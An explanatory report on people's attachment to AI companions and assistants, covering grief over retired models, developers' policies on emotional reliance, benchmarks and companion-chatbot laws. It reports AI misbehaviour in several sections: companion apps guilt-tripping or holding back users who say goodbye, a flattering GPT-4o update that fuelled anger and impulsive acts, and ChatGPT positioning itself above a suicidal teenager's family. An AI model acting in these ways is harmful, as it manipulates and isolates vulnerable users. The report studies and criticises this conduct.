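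The option to return to the original companion helped when the companion had turned cold, apparently because people were less likely to feel they had lost the original. They still mourned, though. When the companion hadn't changed, the option made people feel slightly worse, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

Users can mourn a companion even when it has improved. In a further experiment with 302 users, they mourned slightly more for a companion that had become better at understanding people than for an unchanged one (21 versus 14). They mourned much more (40) for a companion that could now talk to 8,000 people at once and love 600 of them, though some of that may have been jealousy.

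All of these people were imagining a loss, and they may have been wrong about how they would feel. But the experiments support the idea that some users care about a particular companion, not just about having one that works, which is a part of attachment that the forum posts leave uncertain.

### Attachment, work and the loss of choice

ChatGPT users had more varied reasons to object than Replika users did. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% expressed reliance on it for work, and 6% expressed both. One person called it "my safe haven", a term attachment researchers also use. Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English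 reactions, quotes a similar range of comments, from someone who had cried all morning to someone who thought the new model reasoned badly.

The 27% is a share of posts rather than people. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, whose holders had chosen to join a campaign.

Lai also examined whether being forced to switch made people angrier, sadder, or both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to make demands about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Of the 31 posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% made such demands. The lack of choice seems to explain the campaign better than it explains the sadness. If that's right, letting people choose among several new models would address the complaint about rights but do little for someone who misses the old one.

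Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of posts were mainly about finding an alternative. These figures suggest that posters saw GPT-4o as irreplaceable, though people who had happily moved to another model had no reason to keep posting #Keep4o. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work against a human's.

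Users often complained that the newer models had less empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this and found no drop in empathy. That wouldn't make users' grief for the older models a mistake, since you would miss your sister even if a stranger were just as kind.

### Protest, despair and reorganisation

Users' reactions resemble the protest, despair and reorganisation that Bowlby described after separation from an attachment figure. #Keep4o was a protest in this sense and also a political campaign, and it brought GPT-4o back within a day.

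Protest includes searching for the lost figure, and some users did this by trying to restore their companion, which the bereaved can't do. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about companions that had changed or gone. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it, by feeding old conversations into a new model or moving the companion to another service. One person kept loading in saved letters and memories, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and felt addicted to the cycle.

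Some posts show despair, such as one in Lai's collection whose writer was "in full grief mode". People who saw the loss as final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on, sometimes to another companion, which is closer to reorganisation.

Reorganisation doesn't always mean letting go. Davis and Granqvist give the example of the poet Rumi, whose beloved friend and spiritual guide Shams disappeared in 1248. Rumi searched for him for years and wrote many poems in mourning. He finally announced that he and Shams had become one in spirit, and devoted the rest of his life to God. Someone who moves her AI companion to another app might be reorganising the bond, as Rumi eventually did, or she might still be searching for the companion she lost.

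No one has followed the same chatbot users through all three phases, so we don't know whether they happen in order. After the Replika update, sad posts (43 a day) and angry ones (30 a day) increased together, and the data ended within a month, before most people would have recovered. Anger is also weak evidence of attachment, since customers were furious when Coca-Cola changed its recipe. It is better evidence when users search for the old companion even though a working substitute is available.

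OpenAI may have prolonged the protest by giving in and then removing the model again. Infants cry harder when crying only sometimes works, and #Keep4o posts peaked around the second removal, even though users had two weeks' warning. But the movement had also had six months to organise, which may help explain the peak.

### When God seems to leave

Davis and Granqvist write that believers can feel distress or anger when God seems absent, and that these feelings may turn into grief if the distance persists. The experience has something in common with an update to an AI assistant, since the believer can still pray and the user can still type, but neither gets the response they used to.

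A believer has more room to interpret God's silence than a ChatGPT user has to interpret a model's change or withdrawal. Nobody announces why God has gone silent, so the believer can see it as a test, a punishment, or something she will understand later, and any of these lets the relationship continue. The ChatGPT user can read a blog post that gives the date and the reason.

When users know that a company decided to change or withdraw their companion, they can blame the company instead of the companion. In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, many people separated the two. They described the companion as possessed, or trapped behind a safety system, and still loved it. A believer would struggle to blame someone else for controlling God, but she can separate God from the church. Many people who leave a religion keep a private spirituality centred on God, and a user who takes her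 companion to another service does something similar.

However, knowing that a company took the companion away can also keep users hoping, because the company could give it back. This may be one reason so many people got stuck trying to repair theirs.

Some users did blame the companion and felt that it had broken up with them. This reaction is closer to feeling rejected by God, and anxious people should be especially prone to it because they already expect rejection.

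A believer who loses faith altogether may conclude that nobody was ever there, whereas many users already accept that their companion is software. An update needn't overturn a belief for these users, but it can still change how they see the past. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may feel deceived when they discover that corporate decisions shaped a relationship that had seemed genuine.

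Religions also have long experience of helping people through such periods, and other believers may have been through the same thing. Chatbot users mostly rely on one another for support. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some held digital funerals. Outside user communities, people who mourn a chatbot are often mocked, which makes it harder for them to ask for comfort.

### Who is likely to suffer most?

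According to attachment theory, people high in attachment anxiety should suffer most. They tend to see themselves as unlovable and unable to cope, so a suddenly cold companion would seem to confirm their fears. Avoidant people should show less distress, though they may still feel it. Secure people may grieve too but should find it easier to get comfort from someone else. If the assistant that Owen and Nadia use changed overnight, Nadia might be sad and tell her sister, but Owen would have lost the confidant he normally turns to.

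People whose chatbot makes up for missing human support should therefore be particularly vulnerable. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, six of whom described past trauma such as bereavement. Platform changes were more disruptive for the participants than anything their friends, online communities or the public said about the relationship. But five of the 13 had a human partner, so not everyone who loves a chatbot is alone.

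None of these studies measured users' attachment patterns before a real change. The Reddit and X studies used no questionnaires, the experiments used imaginary updates, and Lee and colleagues recruited people after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. Measuring attachment afterwards isn't enough, because someone who has just lost a companion may seem more anxious than usual.

When a company announces a model's retirement in advance, researchers have time to set up a study of how losing it affects users. OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-5, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). During such a notice period, researchers could measure attachment, loneliness and mood in people who use the model for comfort, then follow them for six months alongside similar people whose model isn't being retired.

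### What might make an ending easier?

Advance notice is the simplest measure. One person in Lai's study wished for "a chance to say goodbye", and even two weeks gives people that. But the peak in posting in February 2026 suggests that notice doesn't prevent distress, and may partly make people grieve earlier. Nobody has tested how much notice works best. A company could find out by telling a randomly chosen group of users earlier than the rest.

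Letting people end the relationship themselves might help more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that those who had done so seemed more at peace with it. One person's companion had helped them realise that they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then left the companion because they wanted to live offline. The companion seems to have been a secure base. But people who choose to leave are probably ready to, so if a company nudged others into leaving, they might not feel the same peace.

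Poonsiriwong and colleagues nevertheless designed some gradual endings. They drew the companion as a cloud, which people expect to drift away. When the user does something brave, such as contacting a friend, the app suggests that it may be time to finish and reviews what she has learned. These designs are only illustrations, and nobody has tested them on users yet. The timing worries me because an anxious user could easily learn that phoning a friend means losing the companion. Knox and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which the companion gradually becomes more independent. They point out that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, found a partner and moved away instead of dying.

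The best evidence supports continued access, since the option to go back reduced how much users expected to mourn, but someone has to pay for it. Knox and colleagues propose insurance to keep a companion running if its maker fails, or contracts that require the maker to release the code.

Users could keep exported conversations as a keepsake, much like letters from someone who has died. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that continuing the bond this way would encourage dependence, but many bereaved people keep such a bond and still rebuild their lives. Dependence is probably more likely if the user keeps trying to use the conversations to bring the companion back than if they only reread them.

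A company that promises to transfer a companion is promising too much, because an export can't carry over the companion's character, which seems to matter most. People judge whether someone is still the same individual more by moral character and personality than by memories. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that an OpenAI developer said GPT-4o's character can't be reproduced, because chance affects how each model turns out in training.

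The new model will also have to answer questions about the old one. Suppose that the morning after a switch, Owen asks his assistant if it's still the one that helped him through a breakup. If the new model says yes, he will soon notice the difference and may spend weeks trying to get the "real" one back. If it says the old one is trapped somewhere, he will have even more reason to try.

A better answer would tell him that he is now talking to a different model, that it can see whatever notes the app has kept, and that the company made the change. It should say whether the old model is still available, and until when. It could add that missing the old model is understandable and ask if he has told anyone else about it. Criticizing the old model would only make him feel foolish for having cared. No one has tested these answers, but they would at least not leave him unsure whether anything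 has ended.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has made the most detailed commitments. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models when it retires them. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other labs, but that users still needed some form of access to old models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation for retiring models, which is that the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

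In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model, according to a passage reproduced in Kellogg's *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025). The website OwnYourAI reports that Anthropic then published a trial support page for people moving between models.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the effect on users who value particular models among the downsides of retirement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception and kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers. For other models, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make them public again "at some point" (*Model deprecations*).

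Stored weights are no comfort to someone who wants to talk to a withdrawn model now. They may even make the loss harder to accept, because the model might come back but nobody knows when. That isn't a reason to delete the weights, but a company that keeps them should make clear that this doesn't mean it plans to bring the model back.

OpenAI lets organisations turn on older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This suits firms that need time to update their software better than it suits people who are losing a companion.

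OpenAI also gave GPT-4o's users little stability afterwards. It partly justified retiring the model by citing improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 less than a month later, so users who had settled in with it had to adjust to another model.

### When the old model is the problem

Both changes had a safety reason. Italy wanted to protect children from sexual content, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI also said that the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. If a model does that to people in distress, their attachment to it isn't enough reason to keep it running.

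Users' attachment to a model may be part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. But people also fight to keep good doctors and good schools, so a strong protest shows that users value the model without showing whether it's good for them.

A company can be right to act quickly against a real danger, but some people will still suffer. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, though some users called it "absolute hell".

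Danger doesn't justify failing to tell users what is happening. Luka could have told them on the first day what it had removed and why. OpenAI, by contrast, evidently didn't think paying customers had to lose GPT-4o at once, since it brought the model back for six months. It could have announced an end date in August and given them six months to prepare instead of two weeks.

During those months, OpenAI compromised by letting people keep GPT-4o but sending some sensitive conversations to another model. This makes sense for safety, because a bad answer does most harm when someone is upset. But for a user attached to GPT-4o, it replaces the attachment figure just when they turn to it for comfort. If a company believes that a model can't safely talk to people in distress, it should tell users in advance, so that they have time to think about whom else they could call.

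## What do developers and laws require, and how do models behave?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against encouraging unhealthy reliance, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models break such rules less often than its older ones. But nearly all the available tests score only what a model writes and don't measure how it affects users. The first laws on companion chatbots mostly require reminders and plans for users in crisis, and it isn't always clear whether they apply to assistants such as ChatGPT.

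### OpenAI's rule: don't replace other people

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). The section's main rule bars the assistant from engaging in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. OpenAI gave the section "root" authority, which nothing in a conversation can override, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. So on paper, a firm that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model can't switch the rule off.

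The sample replies illustrate the rule. When a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the model should sympathise and offer to talk about it or about something else. It shouldn't say it wishes it could hold the user or tell them how special they are. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may say that closeness is natural, and fine as long as it doesn't harm the user's other relationships, but it may not claim to feel the same way. If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model should ask whether they have told those friends how they feel.

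So OpenAI lets ChatGPT act as a safe haven. It can comfort a lonely user without immediately telling them to phone someone, but it can't claim a special bond or disparage other sources of support. In the same section, OpenAI also addresses the secure base role by telling the model to help users manage their own lives rather than decide for them. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the model should ask when her feelings changed instead of giving a verdict.

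Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues quote messages from his family's testimony to the US Senate. ChatGPT told him that his brother knew only the version of him that he chose to show, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". OpenAI's rule, introduced after his death, forbids this sort of message.

### Anthropic's test: would the user endorse it?

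*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it herself, so relying on Claude is fine. That changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

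Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish giving people what they want now from respecting what they want for themselves. For example, handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit does only the first. If Owen, the anxious man whose girlfriend left, asks for the same reassurance a fifth time, another soothing answer may also give him what he wants now rather than what he wants for himself.

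Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We go back to such friends because they improve our lives, not because we feel compelled to. They also worry that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a guess about how training generalises.

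### Where the two approaches differ

For most users, the two approaches would give the same answer. They could differ for someone who has thought about it and prefers the chatbot, such as a retired man who finds company tiring and is content to spend his evenings talking to an assistant. He would endorse this on reflection, so he seems to pass Anthropic's test, although Claude should still consider his long-term wellbeing. Under OpenAI's rule, the conversations would be a problem if they were gradually reducing his desire for human company, whether or not he minded.

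Both approaches are hard to apply. Claude has to infer what a user would endorse, and people don't always reflect well late at night. A user might defend a long conversation on Friday night and regret it on Sunday. ChatGPT has little information about most of a user's life. An hour of chatting might replace a call to a sister or an hour of lying awake, and the transcript could look the same in both cases.

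Both companies want their models to support people's growth or independence, but neither makes this the test of whether reliance is healthy. An attachment researcher might, and would then care less about how often someone came back than about whether she could do more on her own afterwards.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not match their intentions.

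### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI is stricter about teenagers' bonds with ChatGPT. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version launched in August 2026 for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. This version shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes the company as saying that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend.

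OpenAI's Allison Mishkin told Fortune (2026) that staff had identified the cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with the model. Removing those cues should at least make teenagers feel less need to look after the chatbot, since they have less reason to feel guilty about leaving something that never claims to miss them. It may do less to prevent attachment, because some adults become deeply attached to chatbots they know aren't sentient, and a teenager could still come to rely on a chatbot for comfort.

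Other companies' rules have been far more permissive. Knox and colleagues note that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. Knox and colleagues also note that xAI released a flirtatious, sexually explicit companion in an app reportedly rated as suitable for 12-year-olds.

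### How well do OpenAI's models follow the rule?

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses* and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, both from October 2025, give OpenAI's first published scores on emotional reliance. The company assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance, and had another language model judge whether GPT-5's replies broke OpenAI's policy. The addendum reports that the August version of GPT-5 complied 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%.

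That is a big improvement, but the test probably overstates it. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so a new model will look better by comparison even if it is only slightly better overall.

Clinicians also saw progress, though the gain was smaller and they compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about reliance. Across these and other mental health conversations, they agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Given that disagreement, a score of 97.6% can show that a model follows OpenAI's policy, but not that 97.6% of its replies are right.

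OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It was looking for worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are attached in the psychologist's sense. Someone who confided in ChatGPT every week and otherwise lived a full life shouldn't count. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can change the figures a lot.

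OpenAI has since made emotional reliance a standard part of its safety testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests designed for under-18s. The tests again use unusually hard cases, so they don't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

These tests also don't show whether users end up better off. Attachment builds over weeks, and a long series of replies could each pass the test while together making someone more dependent. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that hopes to catch this by having chatbots talk at length to simulated users with different characteristics. The team is also reading court documents to learn how real cases escalated. Simulations could help developers find dangerous behaviour before a release,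 but they can't measure effects on a user's real life, such as losing touch with friends, so researchers would still need to check the results against real people.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps have behaved much worse when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of about 37% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic.

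Some companions objected that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something interesting that the user would miss. Others said they needed the user, pressed for an answer, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. A few described physically holding the user back, which HBS AI Institute says suggests that the user isn't free to leave. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

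The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. After the most effective type of manipulative reply, people engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as they did after a neutral goodbye. The increase looks especially large because people do very little after a neutral goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong chats by a few minutes might lose customers.

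The experiments measured how long people stayed, not whether they became lonelier or more attached. Most participants had no history with the chatbot, so the experiments couldn't test De Freitas's prediction that guilt works best on the most attached users.

An AI companion that protests whenever the user leaves is close to the opposite of a secure base. A child who has to comfort her parent before she can leave the room may well stay, but that won't make her more confident about exploring.

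### Tests of other models

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Reddit posts about AI companions to build INTIMA, a test of 368 emotionally charged messages. A language model labels whether each reply reinforces companionship, for example by flattering the user or claiming human feelings, or maintains boundaries, for example by pointing the user towards other people. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 in 2025, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

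Those models are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. INTIMA's scores also don't account for who receives a reply. The same warm answer might give Nadia, the securely attached woman, what she needs before she phones her sister, but keep Owen typing for another hour.

HumanAgencyBench, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), covers more than companionship. Its six measures include whether a model encourages learning, leaves important decisions to the user and maintains social boundaries. Language models wrote the users' requests and graded the answers of 20 assistants. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. A model can therefore score well overall on "supporting autonomy" and still have a serious weakness.

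Anthropic has also studied real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had Claude classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations by how much they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, from about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs to one in 6,000 for actions. The severe action cases included people who had Claude write messages to partners or relatives and sent them more or less as written. Signs of severe attachment to Claude appeared in about one in 1,200 conversations.

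This study comes closest to measuring what happens to users, because some came back to the conversation and said they regretted what they had done. But most people don't report back to a chatbot, and the researchers couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended.

| Test | What it scores | Models or apps | What it measures about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reliance tests | Whether replies break OpenAI's policy | OpenAI's, up to GPT-6 Astra | Nothing |
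| Goodbye study | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Six companion apps in 2025 | How long people stayed and how they felt about the app |
| INTIMA | Reinforcing companionship or keeping boundaries | Four models from 2025 or earlier | Nothing |
| HumanAgencyBench | Six kinds of support for users' agency | 20 assistants in 2025 | Nothing |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Potential to distort beliefs, values and actions | Claude | Ratings, and regrets mentioned in the chat |

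Good scores matter even without evidence about outcomes, because some replies are clearly wrong without a trial to show harm, such as a chatbot telling a teenager that it knows him better than his brother does. Evidence about outcomes matters more for ordinary warmth, where it's far less obvious which replies do harm.

### Why companies might encourage reliance

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, given during or just after a conversation, when a soothing or flattering answer feels best. These ratings don't measure effects that appear weeks later, such as a user no longer calling friends. A model trained this way can learn to please people in ways that harm them, without anyone at the company intending it.

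The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of Claude. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their judgement, but tended to give lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

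Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong financial incentives to maximise time spent, messages sent and return visits, and that this encourages flattery and the use of memory to make a chatbot feel more personal. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a popular companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

The strength of the incentive depends on how a product makes money. A subscriber who talks to an assistant for two hours a night pays the same as one who uses it twice a week, and costs more to serve. The company still wants both to renew, and may prefer the heavy user because she is less likely to cancel. The incentive is stronger for products funded by advertising, since every extra hour of use is another chance to show an advert.

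In its account of how it wrote the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording rightly allows for time that benefits users, but OpenAI decides what counts as beneficial. Outsiders could check the commitment more easily if the company published how long users' emotional conversations last and whether its updates make them longer.

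### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, were the first American statutes aimed at these products. China's internet regulator published draft rules on "humanlike" AI services in December 2025. The table shows the two state laws as enacted and the Chinese rules as drafted, which may differ from the final version.

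| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Tell users it's an AI if they could reasonably be misled | Tell users it isn't human at the start, and every three hours in long sessions | Tell users it's an AI, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Dependence | No general rule | No general rule | Don't design services to replace social contact or cause addiction; step in when users show signs of dependence |
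| Minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rules | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Provide an easy way out and don't obstruct users who want to leave |

California and New York also require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

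Neither the New York law nor the California law addresses the behaviour that De Freitas and his colleagues documented. Under New York's law, a companion chatbot could remind a user that it isn't human and, a minute later, plead with her not to go. An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

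The Chinese draft addresses dependence directly, which makes it harder to comply with, because companies must decide what dependence looks like and regulators must judge whether they are right. Providers that look for dependence must also monitor users' most private conversations closely. This harms privacy anywhere, but more so in a country where the state can demand the records.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative techniques since February 2025. The ban could cover a companion chatbot that pressures people to stay in a conversation, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove if the only evidence were an extra ten minutes of chatting.

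### Do the laws cover ChatGPT?

California's definition depends mostly on what a chatbot can do. It covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over multiple interactions, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all meet social needs, and people use them for much more than technical help, so there is a good argument that the law covers them. Shi and colleagues call the definition "reasonably broad" but want legislators to remove any doubt.

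New York's definition is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could argue that this excludes an assistant designed to answer questions and write code, even if many people confide in it. The Chinese draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, which could include an assistant when it behaves that way.

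A law that covers only products sold as companions wouldn't protect people who open an assistant for something else and then start confiding in it. This gap matters if that happens often.

Shi and colleagues also want regulation to address gradual change, because existing rules mostly cover single conversations. They would require assistants to warn new users that emotional conversations may change whom they turn to for support, and to notify users when a practical conversation becomes an emotional one. Large platforms would have to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human contact. The audits seem the most useful proposal, because they would provide the evidence about users that current tests lack.

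Their proposal to limit an assistant's memory of emotional conversations is riskier. It might slow attachment, since people feel closer to someone who remembers them. But users would still confide in the assistant, and some would later find that it had forgotten a crisis they had told it about.

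## Which responses would support a user's autonomy?

A model probably supports a user's autonomy best if it comforts her when she is upset and then leaves her decisions to her. This advice comes mainly from research on couples, where people whose partners accept their need for support tend to act more independently. Researchers have tested little of it on chatbot users, and a chatbot differs from a partner in ways that could weaken or reverse the effect.

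### The dependency paradox

Attachment theory predicts that comforting people whenever they ask will make them ask less often, at least if their need for comfort is real. Brooke Feeney, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this on couples in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007).

In one study, a member of each couple rated statements such as "I am responsive to my partner's needs", to measure how far they accepted the other's dependence. The other member worked on hard puzzles in a separate room and received computer messages that seemed to come from the partner. An experimenter was actually sending them, and they contained hints, advice and sometimes complete solutions. *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that people with more accepting partners solved more of the puzzles on their own and turned down more of the help.

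In the other study, people named a goal they wanted to achieve on their own. Six months later, those with more accepting partners were more likely to have achieved it without the partner's direct help. This makes sense because people who know that help will come if they need it can risk trying without it first.

Feeney controlled the messages, but she couldn't control how accepting people's real partners were. It may be easier to be patient with a capable person, who asks for less. Confident people might also choose kinder partners and reach more of their goals. Experiments that vary the support itself avoid this problem. *The importance of relational support for attachment and exploration needs* (Feeney and Collins, 2019) describes one in which people who expected little support from others did better on a difficult task when researchers offered them some. People who expected support performed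 equally well with or without the offer. So support can improve performance, at least within a single session.

Later research led by Feeney came closer to measuring boldness. Carnegie Mellon University reports that people with supportive spouses were more likely to take on a potentially rewarding challenge, and that those who did were happier months later.

But thinking about a helpful partner can also make people put in less effort themselves. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*, people who had thought about their partner's help with fitness planned to put less effort into fitness the following week than a comparison group did. In another experiment, 74 students could put off a useful academic task by playing with a puzzle. Those who had thought about how their partner helped them academically put it off for longer.

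Perhaps the difference is that these people were thinking of help with the work itself, while Feeney was studying how partners respond to distress. An assistant can calm Owen, the anxious man whose girlfriend left, before he writes to her about the flat, or it can write the message for him. Writing it for him gives him a reason not to try.

### Being available without taking over

According to Feeney and Collins, a partner who acts as a secure base is available, encourages the other person and doesn't interfere. They review a study in which married people tried an unfamiliar task with their spouse present. People whose spouses gave this kind of support were more enthusiastic, persisted longer and performed better. When the spouse took over or gave unneeded advice, people's self-esteem fell and they performed poorly.

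Interfering is probably the easiest mistake for an assistant to make, because it can always generate more suggestions. If Nadia, the securely attached user, mentions that she is seeing her ex tomorrow, she may only want to tell someone, but an assistant might give her a script, two alternatives and a warning about her tone.

Encouragement on its own may do little for anxious people. In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) asked 326 newlyweds how much their partners reassured them and how well their partners supported their personal goals. Goal support predicted a fall in attachment anxiety over the next year only in people who also felt reassured, and this pattern was stronger in more anxious people. These were people's own impressions of their partners, which anxiety can distort. The findings support giving both kinds of help but don't show which should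 come first. The case for starting with comfort comes from attachment theory, which holds that frightened people have little attention for anything except safety.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory offers a more practical account of encouragement. It holds that people do best when they feel their actions are their own (autonomy), that they can do things well (competence) and that they are connected to others (relatedness). Relying on other people is compatible with autonomy in this sense, since someone can freely decide to ask for help. Davis and Granqvist connect this theory to attachment theory, writing that a secure base meets needs for competence, autonomy and growth.

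*Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes a chatbot for couples whose behaviour is based on self-determination theory. The chatbot offers choices, lets people go at their own pace, and avoids words such as "must" and "should". It also matches its help to what the person can manage at the moment, without overloading them or doing everything for them.

### How a chatbot differs from a partner

The people in Feeney's studies depended on partners who had limits. A husband might fall asleep, have a bad day of his own, or say he has heard enough. His wife then has to cope alone for a while, and may find that she can. A chatbot has no such limits, and nobody knows whether accepting someone's dependence still makes them more independent when that acceptance is unlimited.

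A partner also needs support in return, and giving it may remind a person that they are capable too. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, call conversation with a chatbot "structurally asymmetric", because the user discloses and the system responds without being vulnerable or accountable. This might be an advantage for anxious people, because they can't let down a chatbot that needs nothing from them. In *Fostering Attachment Security*, a study of romantic relationships, situations of mutual dependence seemed to make people more anxious.

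The biggest difference from leaning on a partner is that leaning on a chatbot may replace a human relationship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If that finding holds up, a flattering chatbot could discourage people from seeing their friends even while its replies encourage them to. Choosing the support may not prevent this, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that support from AI shifts people's preferences whether or not they chose it.

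In the four-week trial that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, the cold versions left people no better off emotionally or socially than the warm ones, so the trial doesn't support making models cold. A more sensible conclusion is that a chatbot should deliberately leave some of the work to the user, as a human partner does simply by having limits.

### From couples to chatbots

When someone is upset, a model should respond to the feeling first, then ask what they want to do about the problem. It shouldn't always stop at comfort. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people tended to express dependency after telling a companion about their problems and receiving support.

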